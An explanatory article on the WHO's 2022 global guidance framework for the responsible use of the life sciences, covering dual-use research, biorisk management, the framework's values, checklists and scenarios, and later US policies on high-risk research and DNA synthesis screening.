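# The WHO Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences (2022)

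## What the framework covers and the values it rests on

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, launched its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* on 13 September 2022. The framework offers guidance on preventing harm from research in the life sciences, meaning all the sciences that deal with living organisms or their products. Its main audience is policy-makers and regulators, followed by scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, companies and citizens' groups. The framework is voluntary, and the WHO does not intend it to be prescriptive or to set specific standards. Each Member State chooses the measures that suit its circumstances.

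*Public health round-up* (2022), a news column in the WHO's *Bulletin*, called the framework the "first global, technical and normative framework of its kind". The WHO had already issued guidance on the same subject in 2010, so the claim to be first rests largely on the new text's wider scientific scope. The framework's norms are values and commitments, which are not binding on governments.

### Dual-use research and the three pillars

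A case from Australia shows the problem behind the framework. Researchers looking for a way to control mice as pests accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent, and a journal published the experiment in 2001, so anyone could read that this was possible. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), two security scholars at the University of Sydney, note in their commentary *Antipodal Biosecurity?* that people often date a dangerous turn in research from that experiment.

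Dual-use research is research done for peaceful and beneficial purposes whose results someone could intentionally misuse to cause harm. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a narrower class of research that someone could easily misapply to cause harm with little or no modification. How narrow it is depends on the definition used. When the US National Institutes of Health applied the American definition, it was funding more than 50,000 projects a year. By Smith and Kamradt-Scott's account, fewer than 800 of them involved agents on the government's list, and the agency designated ten projects as DURC. The WHO framework addresses the wider class, so an institution that screens only for DURC covers only a small part of it.

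The WHO uses the word biorisk for the chance that an accident, or inadvertent or deliberate misuse of the life sciences, harms people, animals, plants or the environment. The harm can come about in several ways:

- **Accident.** A worker catches an infection in the laboratory, or a sample escapes during fieldwork, transport or storage.
- **Unanticipated finding.** An experiment turns up something dangerous that nobody was looking for, as with mousepox.
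- **Inadvertent harmful application.** People apply research in good faith and it does damage that they did not foresee. WHO gives the example of an organism with a gene drive, an engineered element that spreads a trait through a wild population, which regulators assess and approve for release.
- **Deliberate misuse.** Someone means to do harm, as the sender of the anthrax letters did in the United States in 2001.

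This list does not include natural outbreaks. WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022), a summary of expert consultations published four months before the framework, included them in the definition, but the final text omits them and leaves outbreak management to other guidance. A ministry's epidemic plan is therefore not proof that it applies the framework.

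Biorisk management means assessing and reducing these risks, and the WHO bases it on three pillars. Biosafety measures prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Laboratory biosecurity measures protect agents, data, equipment and skills from theft, unauthorized access, misuse or deliberate release. Oversight of dual-use research includes measures, from legislation to codes of conduct, that help prevent others from using well-meant research to cause harm.

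Two invented cases in the earlier WHO summary show how the pillars differ. In the first, a city hospital discovers that vials of a haemorrhagic fever virus are missing, while a neighbouring country has an unexplained outbreak of the same disease. This is a failure of laboratory biosecurity, and it could happen at a hospital that does no research. In the second, a visiting scientist develops a new method for modifying influenza virus and submits a paper on it, and the journal's editor cannot tell whether the paper contains information that someone could misuse. This is a question of dual use, which can arise even when no vials are missing and no workers are ill.

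The terms "biosafety" and "biosecurity" have different meanings across languages and fields. Some languages have a single word for both. Environmental regulators use "biosafety" for the effects of genetically modified organisms on biodiversity, and in agriculture "biosecurity" means keeping out pests and diseases. The WHO therefore asks individuals and institutions to define the terms they use, and checking for these definitions is a sensible first step in reviewing any national policy that claims to follow the framework.

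The framework covers health-related research wherever it happens, including in universities, drug companies, do-it-yourself laboratories and diagnostic laboratories, and on sampling trips during outbreaks. It also extends beyond pathogens to fields such as neuroscience. The WHO has been inconsistent about biodefence. Its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) states that the framework does not explicitly refer to biodefence research, but the framework's chapter on scope names biodefence laboratories among the settings where risks can arise. Either way, the WHO considers the guidance equally applicable to biodefence laboratories.

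### What was missing before 2022

International law had long forbidden biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war but not their possession. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing, acquiring, transferring and stockpiling them, and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapon. However, it has no agreed way to verify that states comply. Its members exchange information about their biological activities as a confidence-building measure and hold regular meetings. UN Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to adopt and enforce laws that keep non-state actors from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control the materials that go into them.

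These instruments deal with weapons and the people who want them. They give a university no procedure for deciding what to do about a worrying result from a legitimate experiment. National rules could have provided one, but WHO found few such rules. Countries were generally stronger on biosafety than on laboratory biosecurity, they often lacked oversight of advanced research, and some had biosafety measures but no national framework for biosecurity or dual-use work. The chapter on these gaps does not give the number of countries concerned, so the finding is the judgement of WHO's experts, not a survey result. The same experts thought that most scientists were unaware of the problem. WHO's account of a September 2021 meeting reported a "predominant lack of awareness" among the more than three million scientists working worldwide (WHO, 2021).

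The WHO had earlier tried to fill the gap with *Responsible life sciences research for global health security*, published in 2010 after several years of groundwork. Slides from a workshop at CISSM (2010), a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, list a scientific working group, three reports, an online consultation and several regional workshops, including one in Iran for 22 countries and one in Kenya for 21. The WHO wrote the guidance mainly for health researchers, laboratory managers and research institutions, and included a self-assessment questionnaire for them. The guidance covered only infectious agents and toxins.

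Smith and Kamradt-Scott called the WHO's 2010 guidance "anodyne". They complained that the WHO had acknowledged its important role as a leader but then conceded to a "country-based approach", which they saw as following its member states rather than leading them. They pointed to the controversy over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible, when the WHO sought to distance itself from any suggestion that it might take on more responsibility for oversight. They concluded that the WHO had neither the resources nor the will to govern research, and that states would have to act for themselves, preferably by making independent review a condition of public funding.

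The 2022 framework is much broader and more detailed than its predecessor, but little has changed on authority. The WHO still holds that no single approach suits every country, that no one international body can be solely responsible for governing biorisks, and that national governments must set the standards. The WHO and its critics agree on who has to act, but disagree on whether this is a realistic division of labour or a failure of leadership. The framework gives someone who saw a failure of leadership in 2014 little reason to change their mind.

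### How the WHO drafted it

Drafting the framework took about two years, with funding from Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry. In 2020 the WHO held three dialogues with academies and science councils, publishers and editors, and research donors. A first consultation on 11 March 2021 settled the scope and led to three expert working groups, on values and principles, on tools and mechanisms, and on awareness and education. By the WHO's count, the groups met about 25 times between June and August. At a second consultation on 7 September 2021, 47 experts discussed the groups' findings and adopted the nine values that the first group had drawn up.

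Two more working groups followed, one to write the glossary and tie the earlier groups' results together, and the other to devise scenarios for testing the framework. In February 2022 the WHO posted a draft for a three-week public consultation, then sent it to outside reviewers. The values therefore come from a fairly small group of people. The working group that identified them had thirteen members, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as rapporteur, and the wider public commented only on a nearly finished text.

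### The nine values

The WHO based its list on the values in its 2021 framework for governing human genome editing. It describes them as "touchstones" for ethical judgement. They are meant to set out scientists' ethical commitments, provide a basis for policy, and give people with different beliefs a common language. Each value comes with a set of commitments, one of which is included in the table.

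| Value | One of its commitments |
|---|---|
| Health, safety and security | Use appropriate biosafety and biosecurity measures so that knowledge, materials and skills do not cause harm |
| Responsible stewardship of science | Put foreseeable harms through a multidisciplinary review |
| Integrity | Report possibly illegal, unethical or unsafe research to the relevant authorities |
| Fairness | Set up confidential reporting and investigation that protects both those who raise concerns and those they accuse |
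| Openness, transparency, honesty and accountability | Conduct regular audits of compliance with biosafety and biosecurity policies |
| Inclusiveness and collaboration | Involve people from the social sciences and humanities in the design and pursuit of research |
| Social justice | Give scientists in low- and middle-income countries equitable access to research training |
| Intergenerational justice | Manage and mitigate harms that might fall on future generations |
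| Public education, engagement and empowerment | Engage the public in deliberation about possible future uses and misuses of research |

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. An outsider can establish whether an institution holds regular audits or has a confidential channel for complaints, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish that it had considered "the needs (and aspirations) of all", another commitment under social justice. The WHO also allows users to adapt the values and commitments to their own circumstances, so a claim to follow them means rather little until the institution has written down its own version, which an assessor should ask to see.

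WHO softened the wording on scientists' responsibility for consequences before publication. In the consultation summary, it held the scientific community accountable for the "design, pursuit and consequences" of research. In the final text, it holds scientists accountable only for design and pursuit, and asks them to "carefully consider" the potential consequences. Under intergenerational justice, "accepting responsibility for" the consequences of one's actions became "engaging with" them. The public consultation and the outside review both took place between the working groups' meetings and the final version, and either may explain the change. The change removes the one commitment that would have held scientists accountable for the consequences of their research, though there is a decent argument for it, since a researcher cannot control what a stranger does with a published result.

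The final text also softened the rule on publication. Under the summary, if an assessment found wide dissemination to be a threat, dissemination "should be curtailed", and the authors might have to leave the paper unpublished. In the final text, a decision to curtail dissemination "may be taken" only "on rare occasions", and the fallback is a paper "not published in full". Both versions require the published paper to disclose that its authors held something back. Openness and security conflict here, and the WHO does not rank them.

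### The three-part test

Responsible stewardship of science contains the nearest thing in the list to a decision rule. It asks for a multidisciplinary review of the harms that a piece of research might reasonably be expected to cause, whether by accident, inadvertently or on purpose. The reviewers assess three things:

1. whether the risks they have identified are proportionate to the potential benefits of the research;
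2. whether less risky forms of research could be equally beneficial;
3. whether it is advisable to modify the research design, or the plans for dissemination and publication.

A project whose benefits easily outweigh its risks can still fail the test if a safer experiment would yield the same benefits. A project with no safer substitute may become acceptable if its design is changed. The WHO adds that the question of modification may arise during the research or after it ends. In the mousepox case, a panel that met before the experiment would have seen a pest-control project and might well have approved it. The danger appeared with the result, when the only decision left was what to publish. An institution that applies the test only at the proposal stage will miss cases of this kind.

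The commitment to proportionality is the weak point because it sets no threshold or scale. WHO acknowledges that risks and benefits are both hard to measure, partly because it is unclear who benefits, over what period and by what indicator. For basic research, whose uses may be decades away, it accepts that comparing risks and benefits may be hard to do at all, and suggests concentrating on assessing and managing the risks. It also cites a pilot exercise by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, and the US National Academies, which found that qualitative frameworks help people discuss security risks systematically, but that frameworks for assessing benefits were still needed. In February 2026, WHO acknowledged that there was still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. Two competent panels could apply the test to the same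 project in good faith and reach opposite answers, so anyone checking its use has to look at the panel's reasons as well as its decision.

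## The six steps and what each party is asked to do

The three-part test is a way to judge a single project. For building the arrangements around it, the WHO offers a procedure of six steps, each with an expected output:

1. Identify and assess risks and benefits. Scientists finish with a risk assessment of their planned work, made before the work begins. Governments, institutions, funders and publishers finish with a list of the measures they have for assessing such risks.
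2. Set values and goals. The output is a statement of the values, commitments and goals that apply.
3. Analyse stakeholders. The user identifies everyone who manages the biorisks or bears them, and coordinates with them.
4. Choose tools. The user selects a set of measures that fits the findings of the first two steps.
5. Implement. The chosen measures go into operation.
6. Review. The user checks the whole approach and adapts it where necessary.

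The six steps form a cycle, so a country can use them to look for gaps in the rules it already has. The WHO has written checklists for seven groups: governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers and editors, civil society, and the private sector. The checklists differ mainly in steps 1 and 4, and the other four steps are almost word for word the same in all seven.

### Step 1: risks and benefits

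For a government, step 1 is to take stock of what it already has in place. The WHO asks whether the country has rules on each of the three pillars, whether it licenses laboratories and controls exports, and whether it has plans for safety and security incidents and has tested them in exercises. It also asks for an inventory of stored pathogens and toxins and another of dual-use research. The dual-use inventory is probably harder to compile, because someone must first decide which projects belong in it.

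The best-known aid for that decision is a list of seven types of experiment from the US National Research Council's 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Broadly, these experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make an agent resistant to treatment, make it more virulent, help it spread, change the range of hosts it infects, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The council wanted review and discussion before such experiments began, not a ban. The list covers only microbes and their toxins, but in a second report, in 2006, the council recommended looking beyond them.

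The Netherlands Biosecurity Office, part of the Dutch public health institute, drew on the 2004 list and about twenty other documents to make a free online questionnaire. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes the questionnaire, in which a researcher answers fifteen questions with yes, no or unknown. Eleven concern the biological agent and how the research might change it, one concerns knowledge and technology that others could misuse, and three concern the ecological, economic and social consequences of misuse. The last three cover research that a list of dangerous pathogens would miss, such as work on yeast that can turn sugar into opiates.

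The more questions a researcher answers with "yes", the more likely the project is to have dual-use potential, but there is no cutoff score. A single "yes" or "unknown" is reason enough to talk to the institution's biorisk adviser. The researcher and adviser may then carry out a full risk assessment and write a mitigation plan, and they can take the case to a committee if doubts remain. Fifteen "no" answers make dual-use potential unlikely but do not rule it out. The answers are valid only for the day the researcher gives them, so Vennis and colleagues recommend repeating the scan when a project changes, when it produces an unexpected result, and before publication.

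The Quickscan is for people who work with microorganisms, their products or knowledge about them, so it is of little use for much of the neuroscience that the framework also covers. Outside experts reviewed its questions, but Vennis and colleagues report no trial of whether researchers who use the scan recognize dual-use work more reliably.

None of the fifteen questions is about benefits, and the WHO notes that few of the available assessment frameworks weigh benefits against risks. A panel can start listing possible harms from the known properties of an agent, but it has no similar starting point for benefits, and how much they count depends on what a society values. The first estimate of benefits also comes from the scientist, who has the most reason to be optimistic because scientists have incentives to "articulate and defend" the benefits of their work. The scientists' checklist includes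 a risk assessment in the expected output for all work, but a risk and benefit analysis only "if applicable".

### Step 2: when safety and openness conflict

In step 2, users write down which of the nine values apply to their case and which goals they are pursuing. The WHO suggests six goals: fewer accidents, fewer security incidents, early detection of incidents, rapid response to them, fewer opportunities for misuse, and more information sharing. Users can add others, such as low cost.

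The WHO expects the values to conflict, and every checklist gives the example of health, safety and security conflicting with openness and transparency. Suppose a laboratory finds that a standard diagnostic test misses some strains of a pathogen. Hospitals need to know this quickly to change the test, but the same information would help someone who wanted an infection to go unnoticed. The WHO says that no single approach resolves such conflicts, and it does not rank the two values. It says that local circumstances matter and that people should reach their decision through "open, transparent, honest and accountable processes". Elsewhere it adds that stakeholders should be able to regard the process as fair and legitimate.

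An assessor therefore cannot use the framework to show that a decision to publish or withhold was wrong, but can examine how the institution reached it: who took part, which value it gave less weight, and whether anyone recorded why. Openness is one of the two values in dispute and also governs the procedure for settling the dispute, so a panel that publishes its full reasons for withholding a result may reveal the result. The framework does not address this problem. One workable reading is that the panel publishes its membership, its criteria and the fact of its decision, and keeps the technical reasons on file for auditors.

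### Step 3: who does what

Step 3 calls for a list of the parties and their roles, a strategy for involving them, and a plan for communicating about risk. The WHO describes scientists as the first line of control and research institutions as the second. It makes national governments ultimately responsible for the standards everyone else must meet.

These roles overlap on purpose. The WHO asks scientists, institutions and funders whether the benefits of the research outweigh the risks, and asks editors the same about publishing it. They may well give different answers, and the framework has no rule about whose answer prevails. For example, an institution has to consider whether it agrees with its scientists' analysis, but its checklist does not cover what happens if it disagrees. Step 3 is a good place to settle this in advance, by writing down who has the power to stop a project.

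### Step 4 for governments: lists or risk-based rules

At step 4, every party should keep its measures in proportion to the risk and remember that the only way to eliminate the risk is not to do the work.

Governments have the widest choice of tools, and their main decision is what should trigger the rules. A list-based system applies special rules to named agents. The WHO cites the US Select Agent Regulations, the country's legal framework for laboratory biosecurity. A list is easy to apply because a laboratory either holds a listed agent or does not. The WHO objects that lists soon go out of date, which leaves new technologies outside the rules.

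In a risk-based system, whether research needs oversight depends on the harm it might do. The WHO's example is the United Kingdom, where every organization that carries out genetic manipulation must register with the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and seek its approval for particular types of research. The law also requires an internal committee to review the research and its risk assessments, and the committee can refuse permission.

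In July 2026, four years after the WHO published its framework, the White House replaced its 2024 policy on dual-use research. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an article for the biological research federation FASEB, that the government has moved from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the research's potential consequences. The new policy bars federal funding for two categories, "dangerous gain-of-function research" and "international research of concern". Seven outcomes define the first category. Those named in a notice from Clemson University's compliance office, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), include greater harmfulness, weakened vaccines or immunity, resistance to treatment, easier transmission and a changed host range, all of which closely match the 2004 list. Another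 outcome, bringing back an extinct agent, is not on that list.

The US government has in effect replaced a list of agents with a list of outcomes. The new list does not go out of date when a new pathogen appears, but someone has to predict what an experiment will produce, and people can disagree about the prediction. ASPR, the US preparedness agency, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each attest that a project falls outside the banned categories before it goes ahead. Many of the people who would have to sign are less sure that the standard is clear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the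 rules.

The policy also differs in substance from the WHO's approach, which leaves proportionality to be judged case by case. The United States Government (2026) holds that some research should not take place "in any circumstance". Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) argue that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, so it is too early to know whether they are right.

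A funding ban affects only people who want the funding. The WHO had already observed that countries with dual-use oversight often limit it to publicly funded research. It cites Canada as an exception, because the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires any organization to assess the dual-use risks of its research, however it is funded.

The WHO found that few countries had laws that deal explicitly with dual use. A government that does not want a new law can create an advisory body, as France did in 2015 with its National Consultative Council for Biosecurity, which recommends ways to prevent and detect misuse. It can also give the task to existing biosafety or research ethics committees. This costs little, but ethics committees exist mainly to protect the people and animals in a study, and a project that involves neither might never come before them.

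### Step 4 for scientists and institutions

Scientists come first because they design the work and can change it most easily. The WHO asks them to consider whether a different method, design or organism would make an experiment safer, whether anyone could misuse the data or methods, and whether export controls apply. They should document the assessment so that colleagues and auditors can follow it, and know what to report and to whom. Codes of ethics can help set expectations. One example is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which academies and universities developed with input from scientists in 20 countries. But institutions cannot rely on codes alone, because few scientists are aware of the problem.

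The WHO asks the institution to review the risk assessment and how often the scientists plan to repeat it, confirm that the staff are qualified, and control access to sensitive information. It also asks whether the institution has a biosafety officer or committee, a way to report accidents and breaches, and a confidential channel for complaints.

Germany's main research funder, the German Research Foundation, asks the institutions it supports to set up committees that advise scientists on security-relevant research. The foundation and the national academy, the Leopoldina, run a joint committee that oversees and supports this work. An assessor needs to know which kind of committee an institution has, because the German committees only give advice, while the British ones can turn research down.

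### Step 4 for funders and publishers

Funders can act before research begins. Many leading funders ask about safety, security and dual use on their application forms, and ask peer reviewers to consider the answers. They can also attach conditions to grants, and the WHO suggests some that closely follow the three-part test. The European Commission asks applicants whose projects carry a risk of misuse to consider appointing an independent ethics adviser or a security officer. If a scientist or institution is known to have failed to assess or control biorisks, a funder can review their current and pending grants. The WHO calls this "a powerful tool", and it comes closer to a penalty than anything else the framework offers to parties other than governments.

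The WHO also asks funders and journals whether they protect the careers of researchers who decide not to publish because of concerns about misuse. This is a sensible question, because without that protection scientists harm their own careers when they withhold a paper to keep others safe. The framework does not explain how a funder would reward unpublished work.

Publishers act last, after the work is done and often after colleagues have heard about it. Vennis and colleagues note that the authorities often assess worrying research only at this stage. The WHO asks editors whether they agree with the risk assessment made during the work, whether they have the expertise to spot a problem manuscript, and whether they need to notify a government agency. If a paper poses a threat, the journal can significantly modify it or publish only part of it.

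The checklist alone is not enough for an editor. Its examples of a publication strategy are full publication, delayed publication, and publication alongside opinion pieces, none of which removes anything from the paper. Modified and partial publication appear elsewhere in the framework, but the wording is inconsistent. In the table of values, curtailing dissemination is reserved for "rare occasions". In the chapter on tools, the editor's obligation to make information available "does not apply" once a risk assessment has found that wide publication poses a threat. In 2026 the WHO reported that many editors had voluntarily begun to assess manuscripts for dual use, but not consistently across the field.

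The checklist for companies covers orders as well as research. Companies should verify that a customer is genuine, as firms that make DNA to order already do when they screen requests. The checklist for civil society is mostly questions to ask others, such as whether information about the work is public and who will be liable if something goes wrong.

### Comparing combinations of tools

To help users choose, the WHO lists tools for each group and provides a grid for scoring them against the six goals. One plus sign means "somewhat effective" and four mean "most effective". In the worked example, the WHO scores codes of conduct from scientific societies, oversight and reporting requirements from governments, and funding for applied research on safety and security.

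| Goal | Codes of conduct | Government oversight | Funding of safety and security research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce accidents | ++ | +++ | + |
| Reduce security incidents | ++ | +++ | + |
| Detect incidents early | + | ++ | ++ |
| Respond rapidly | + | ++ | +++ |
| Reduce opportunities for misuse | ++ | +++ | + |
| Exchange information and learn | + | ++ | +++ |

In the grid, oversight scores highest on preventing accidents, security incidents and misuse, and funding scores highest on rapid response and the exchange of information. Early detection is the gap, because no tool scores more than two on it. A country with this mix would go back to the list of tools and look for one that strengthens detection, perhaps a surveillance system for staff exposed to pathogens. Codes of conduct never score highest, but it would be rash to drop them for that reason, because the grid scores each tool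 separately and the WHO argues that tools reinforce one another. A reporting rule, for example, may work better among scientists who already accept a duty to report.

The scores are illustrative and not based on measurements, and the WHO states that the best combination depends on context. The scores are also relative, so adding up a column would mean little. The funding column concerns money for research on safety and security, so its low scores on prevention are not evidence that grant conditions fail to prevent accidents. The example is useful for its method, which is to fill in the grid with local tools and give a reason for each score.

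### Steps 5 and 6: implementation and review

In its brief advice on Step 5, the WHO asks users to consider the feasibility of their measures, secure the resources, set a realistic time frame and win the support of the main stakeholders. The advice is the same for a health ministry and a single scientist, so users are left to do most of the planning themselves.

At step 6 the user updates the risk assessment, asks stakeholders for feedback and judges whether the measures have worked. Unexpected findings may call for a change of strategy during the work, which is how the procedure would deal with a result like that of the mousepox experiment. The WHO does not specify how often to carry out the review or which indicators of effectiveness to use. It makes sense to choose the indicators at step 4, together with the tools, because a user who waits until step 6 may find that nobody collected the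 data.

### Where users can go wrong

An institution could answer every question on its checklist and still be badly run. Most of the questions about oversight are about whether something exists, such as a law, an inventory, a committee or an audit system. A few go further, with the WHO asking governments whether they have exercised their incident plans, scientists whether safety measures are sufficient, and editors whether earlier precautions were enough. For the rest, an assessor has to ask follow-up questions, such as when the last audit took place, what it found, and what changed afterwards.

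The checklists also set no thresholds. The WHO describes them as "establishing a standard of baseline performance", but also as illustrative and not prescriptive, and it does not define how many affirmative answers would meet the baseline. A country with a statutory regulator and a country with a voluntary code could both correctly report that they had completed the procedure. A completed checklist is a useful record of what an institution has looked at, but weak evidence that the institution is safe.

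Three of the ten stakeholder groups have no checklist: educators, standard-setting bodies and international organizations. The WHO encourages them to make their own from the questions in the other checklists. The omission of educators is odd, because the WHO attributes much of the problem to scientists' lack of awareness. Its 2026 questions and answers, which it wrote partly for groups the framework covered in little detail, include sections on laboratory leaders, biodefence scientists and young people, but none on these three groups.

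## How the framework handles emerging technologies, and its scenarios

By 2022 the WHO considered the scope of its 2010 guidance too narrow, and it also had doubts about the term "dual-use". It makes three objections to the usual meaning:

1. In practice, people have applied the term mainly to the deliberate misuse of dangerous pathogens. That leaves out brain research, general tools such as genome editing, and neighbouring fields such as artificial intelligence (AI) and nanotechnology.
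2. A technology can have many functions and applications, and the term does not reflect this.
3. The same research can lead to several kinds of misuse. One person may apply a result recklessly, another negligently, and another in order to do harm.

The WHO adds that definitions of dual-use research concentrate on damage to health, although advances in biology can also affect privacy and human rights. It keeps the term anyway, and its own definition covers only results that someone could "intentionally" misuse to endanger health or the environment, so the third objection applies to that definition too. The broader term "biorisk" makes up for most of this because it includes accidents and inadvertent harm, but neither term clearly covers a loss of privacy. Some agencies already use "dual-use" more broadly. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a programme page of the US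 standards agency, describes the dual-use potential of made-to-order DNA and RNA as a risk of "unintentional or deliberate misuse".

### The fields the framework adds

Synthetic biology, the design or modification of genetic material, could produce new medicines and ways to repair environmental damage, but the WHO worries that it could also produce new pathogens or bring back extinct ones. Neuroscience may help people with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease, but someone could misuse the same knowledge to manipulate how people think, move or behave. The framework includes genome editing as a tool that makes many other kinds of research easier. It includes gene drives because they can cross borders after release and probably can't be recalled. Researchers need quick access to health data in an emergency, but others could exploit the data, so the WHO counts data security as part of biorisk management.

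The WHO notes that the people doing the work have changed too, and now include amateur biologists, new companies and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. It also cautions that many predicted advances never happen, and that some techniques become easy for non-experts sooner than others. Regulators therefore need a way to decide what to watch, rather than writing rules for everything that sounds alarming.

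### Foresight and the 2021 horizon scan

For emerging technologies, the WHO recommends foresight, a systematic way of exploring several possible futures to make better decisions now. Participants from different backgrounds look for developments and side effects that a single group of specialists might overlook. The WHO stresses that foresight is not forecasting, so participants do not try to agree on what will happen.

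One method is the horizon scan, in which experts look for early signs of developments that may matter later. In 2021 an international group carried out a scan of dual-use research for the WHO and identified 15 priority issues. The framework cites this scan in its warnings about cloud laboratories and about misinformation, which can lead the public to misread legitimate research. A scan gives a ministry a list of things to monitor but no rules for dealing with them, and a list from 2021 needs regular updating.

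### The seven scenarios

Scenarios are another foresight method. Annex 1 contains seven invented cases, each with a description of the situation, the risks, the relevant values, questions for the people involved and suggested actions. The WHO intends them for teaching and for testing the framework.

- **Gene therapy.** A cancer researcher's results could help someone make a virus that an existing vaccine no longer stops. The researcher and the biosafety officer must decide whether a safer design would serve, and how much detail to publish.
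- **Neurobiology.** A brain scientist has passed every review without anyone raising misuse, until a conference audience member asks about it. The scientist, the university, the funder and the publisher must work out who should have asked earlier and what to do now.
- **DNA synthesis.** Students in a virus laboratory order genetic material from a commercial supplier. The laboratory, the university and the supplier must decide who may order what.
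- **Mutational scanning.** A peer reviewer warns that a paper on how a pathogen escapes treatment could help someone do harm. The journal editor must decide whether to publish it, in what form, and whom to consult.
- **Mobile public health laboratory.** A director must write safety and security rules for teams that travel to outbreaks at short notice. Governments must settle who has jurisdiction over the laboratory and who owns the samples.
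- **Gene drive.** An ecologist wants to release a gene drive against invasive rats in another country, and officials at home do not know who has to approve it. The governments and communities affected must decide whether to allow it and who pays if it goes wrong.
- **International collaboration.** Two teams divide a study of influenza between a country with strict rules and a country with few. They must decide whether to apply the stricter precautions in both places.

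The neurobiology case has a real counterpart in international law. In November 2021, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted narrowly to prohibit police use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The WHO describes this as the result of a decades-long campaign to close a possible loophole.

In the collaboration case, the WHO would call it "ethics dumping" if the teams had chosen the second country to avoid the first country's rules. To address this, it asks international organizations to create an international minimum standard for oversight. The recommendation is awkward because the WHO is itself an international organization, and its framework sets no specific standards.

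The scenarios also cover a narrower range than the scope the WHO claims for the framework. In five of the seven, the main danger is an infectious agent. The other two are about neurobiology and gene drives, and none is about the misuse of health data.

### The DNA synthesis scenario in full

In one scenario, a graduate student and a supervisor study the body's response to poxviruses in a project that involves a hybrid virus, hoping the work will eventually help with a vaccine. They agree on safety rules with the university's biosafety officer and order some DNA from the cheapest supplier, which does not belong to the industry's screening consortium. Five years later, a second student finds the old records, orders more DNA without telling the supervisor, and takes the first student's material from the freezer. The second student creates a hybrid highly infectious to monkeys and considers infecting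 themselves to see whether it can infect humans.

The WHO puts questions to almost everyone involved:

| Party | What it has to decide |
|---|---|
| Students | Whether the experiment should take place at all, and whose permission they need |
| Supervisor | Who may order materials and use stored viruses, and whether there is a safer way to answer the question |
| Other laboratory members | Whether what they see matches what colleagues say they are doing, and whom to tell if it does not |
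| Biosafety officer | Whether changes to the experiments call for a new risk assessment or stronger protection |
| University | Whether staff may buy only from suppliers that screen orders |
| DNA supplier | Whether the customer has a legitimate need and can handle the material safely |
| Government | Whether to require screening by law or to recommend it |

The first project passed a review, and the WHO accepts that the first student had good intentions. Oversight failed later, when the work changed and nobody reviewed it again. The WHO blames poor training, weak supervision and easy access to animals, viruses and genetic material. It argues that the supplier should have confirmed that the supervisor had approved each order. This is probably the most useful check in the scenario, because the order came from a real university laboratory with a plausible reason to want the material.

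The WHO names two values in this scenario, integrity and responsible stewardship of science, and does not discuss a conflict between them, but its advice does contain conflicts. It asks the supervisor to create an open atmosphere in which students discuss safety freely, but asks the university to restrict who can order and handle materials. It also expects laboratory members to report a colleague's unsafe behaviour, which they may be reluctant to do in a group that depends on trust. Confidential reporting, which comes under fairness, would help, but the scenario does not mention it.

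Most of the suggested tools are ordinary management practices. The supervisor should know which experiments are running. The university should limit ordering to a defined group, keep records and inspect stocks of microorganisms. The supplier might ask for a signature from the supervisor or an institutional authority on orders for sequences from regulated agents.

The WHO uses Germany as an example of how a government can enforce such measures. Every German institution that does genetic engineering must have a biosafety officer. Project leaders must by law take a course on risk assessment before they start. They are personally liable for following the law, and the authorities can fine them. Experiments at the two highest biosafety levels need official authorization before they begin, and inspectors check records and stocks.

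In this scenario, the WHO suggests "laws, regulations or voluntary guidance" on screening without recommending one of them. It does not say who should pay for screening, what a supplier should do after turning down a suspicious order, or whether the first project should have gone ahead. An institution using the case for training could start with the last question, since the three-part test applies to it directly.

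### Screening of DNA orders in 2026

The consortium in the scenario is a real one, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both their customers and the sequences ordered. In 2022 the WHO, citing the consortium's website, reported that 20% of suppliers worldwide were not members and had no legal duty to screen.

That figure may have been optimistic. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. One is for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) to screen orders and customers. This would be an odd target if four-fifths already did so in 2022, so the two figures probably count different things. Another is for 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic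 tests, which is a better measure than membership. A third is to keep bad actors uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This limits how far a government can apply the WHO's value of openness to screening, because publishing detailed results for each supplier could help those actors.

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and an executive order then made screening a condition of federal funding, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out the resulting rules on where federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA. In May 2025 a new executive order directed agencies to revise or replace those rules, and for eighteen months it was unclear what would follow.

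The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes its main requirements. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening systems that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A violation can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

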